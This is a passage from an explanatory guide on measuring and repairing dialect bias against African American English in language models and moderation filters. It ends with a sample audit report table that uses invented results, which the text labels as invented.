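Other repairs reduce only the bias that is measured. Human feedback made GPT-3.5 more complimentary about Black people but hardly changed its judgments of people who write in AAE. Deery and Bailey cite Gonen and Goldberg's finding that a well-known method for removing gender from word embeddings mostly hides the bias. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, found that such methods can even increase bias in a program that uses the treated embeddings to predict people's occupations, because the treatment leaves a less noisy signal of gender. A modified version of the method did reduce the bias. Developers should therefore test the finished filter, however well its parts score.

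Some developers translate AAE into SAE before the model processes it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects that this erases the dialect instead of removing the bias against it. The objection is strongest if users see the translation, as when a writing assistant returns their message in SAE. If a filter scores a hidden translation and the site publishes the original, readers still see the writer's own words. But the filter then depends on a translator that may drop an insult or add one, and the site has no reason to improve how its filter handles AAE.

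The opposite mistake is to make a system imitate the dialect when users haven't asked for it. According to the same study, earlier research found that Black users are hurt by unwanted corrections of their writing, but also that they want to choose when a model uses AAE. A company that steers its chatbot should offer a setting for this choice, and should not assume that a customer wants replies in AAE because they used one word such as "finna". When the system continues or edits the user's own writing, keeping the user's dialect is a sensible default.

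### What an audit report should state

An audit report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurements and challenge the conclusions. It should give the counts behind each percentage and show the results before and after a repair side by side for every group, including those that had no complaint. It should also state who is harmed and why that is wrong. Here is how an auditor might summarize a repair of the uneven filter, with invented results.

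| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and use | Version 2 of the filter, which removes posts automatically when they score above 0.70 |
| Groups and texts | Posts from one week, by writers who stated their own dialect and agreed to take part |
| Labels | Three speakers of each dialect judged the posts without seeing the filter's decisions |
| Wrongful removals, majority | 450 of 9,000 before the repair (5%), 450 of 9,000 after (5%) |
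| Wrongful removals, minority | 150 of 1,000 before (15%), 70 of 1,000 after (7%) |
| Remaining gap | 2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Missed abuse, minority | 20 of 100 before, 24 of 100 after; too few posts to rule out chance |
| Cause | Mainly annotators' mistakes: relabeling reduced the errors, while adding posts with the old kind of labels did not |
| Matched-guise test | The model still rates the same content as slightly more aggressive in the minority dialect |
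| Complaint | The filter still silences minority writers more often, and few of them know how to appeal |
| Decision | The head of moderation accepts the remaining gap for three months, with appeals to moderators who know the dialect |
| Next audit | In three months, or sooner if the company changes the model, the cut-off or the annotators |

The entry for missed abuse helps readers spot a repair that only makes the filter more lenient. Anyone who later uses the same model for another task should treat the matched-guise result as a warning. The entry for the decision identifies who is responsible for the remaining gap. If the auditor could not establish something, such as the dialect of writers who declined to take part, the auditor should say so in the report and estimate how much it could change the result.
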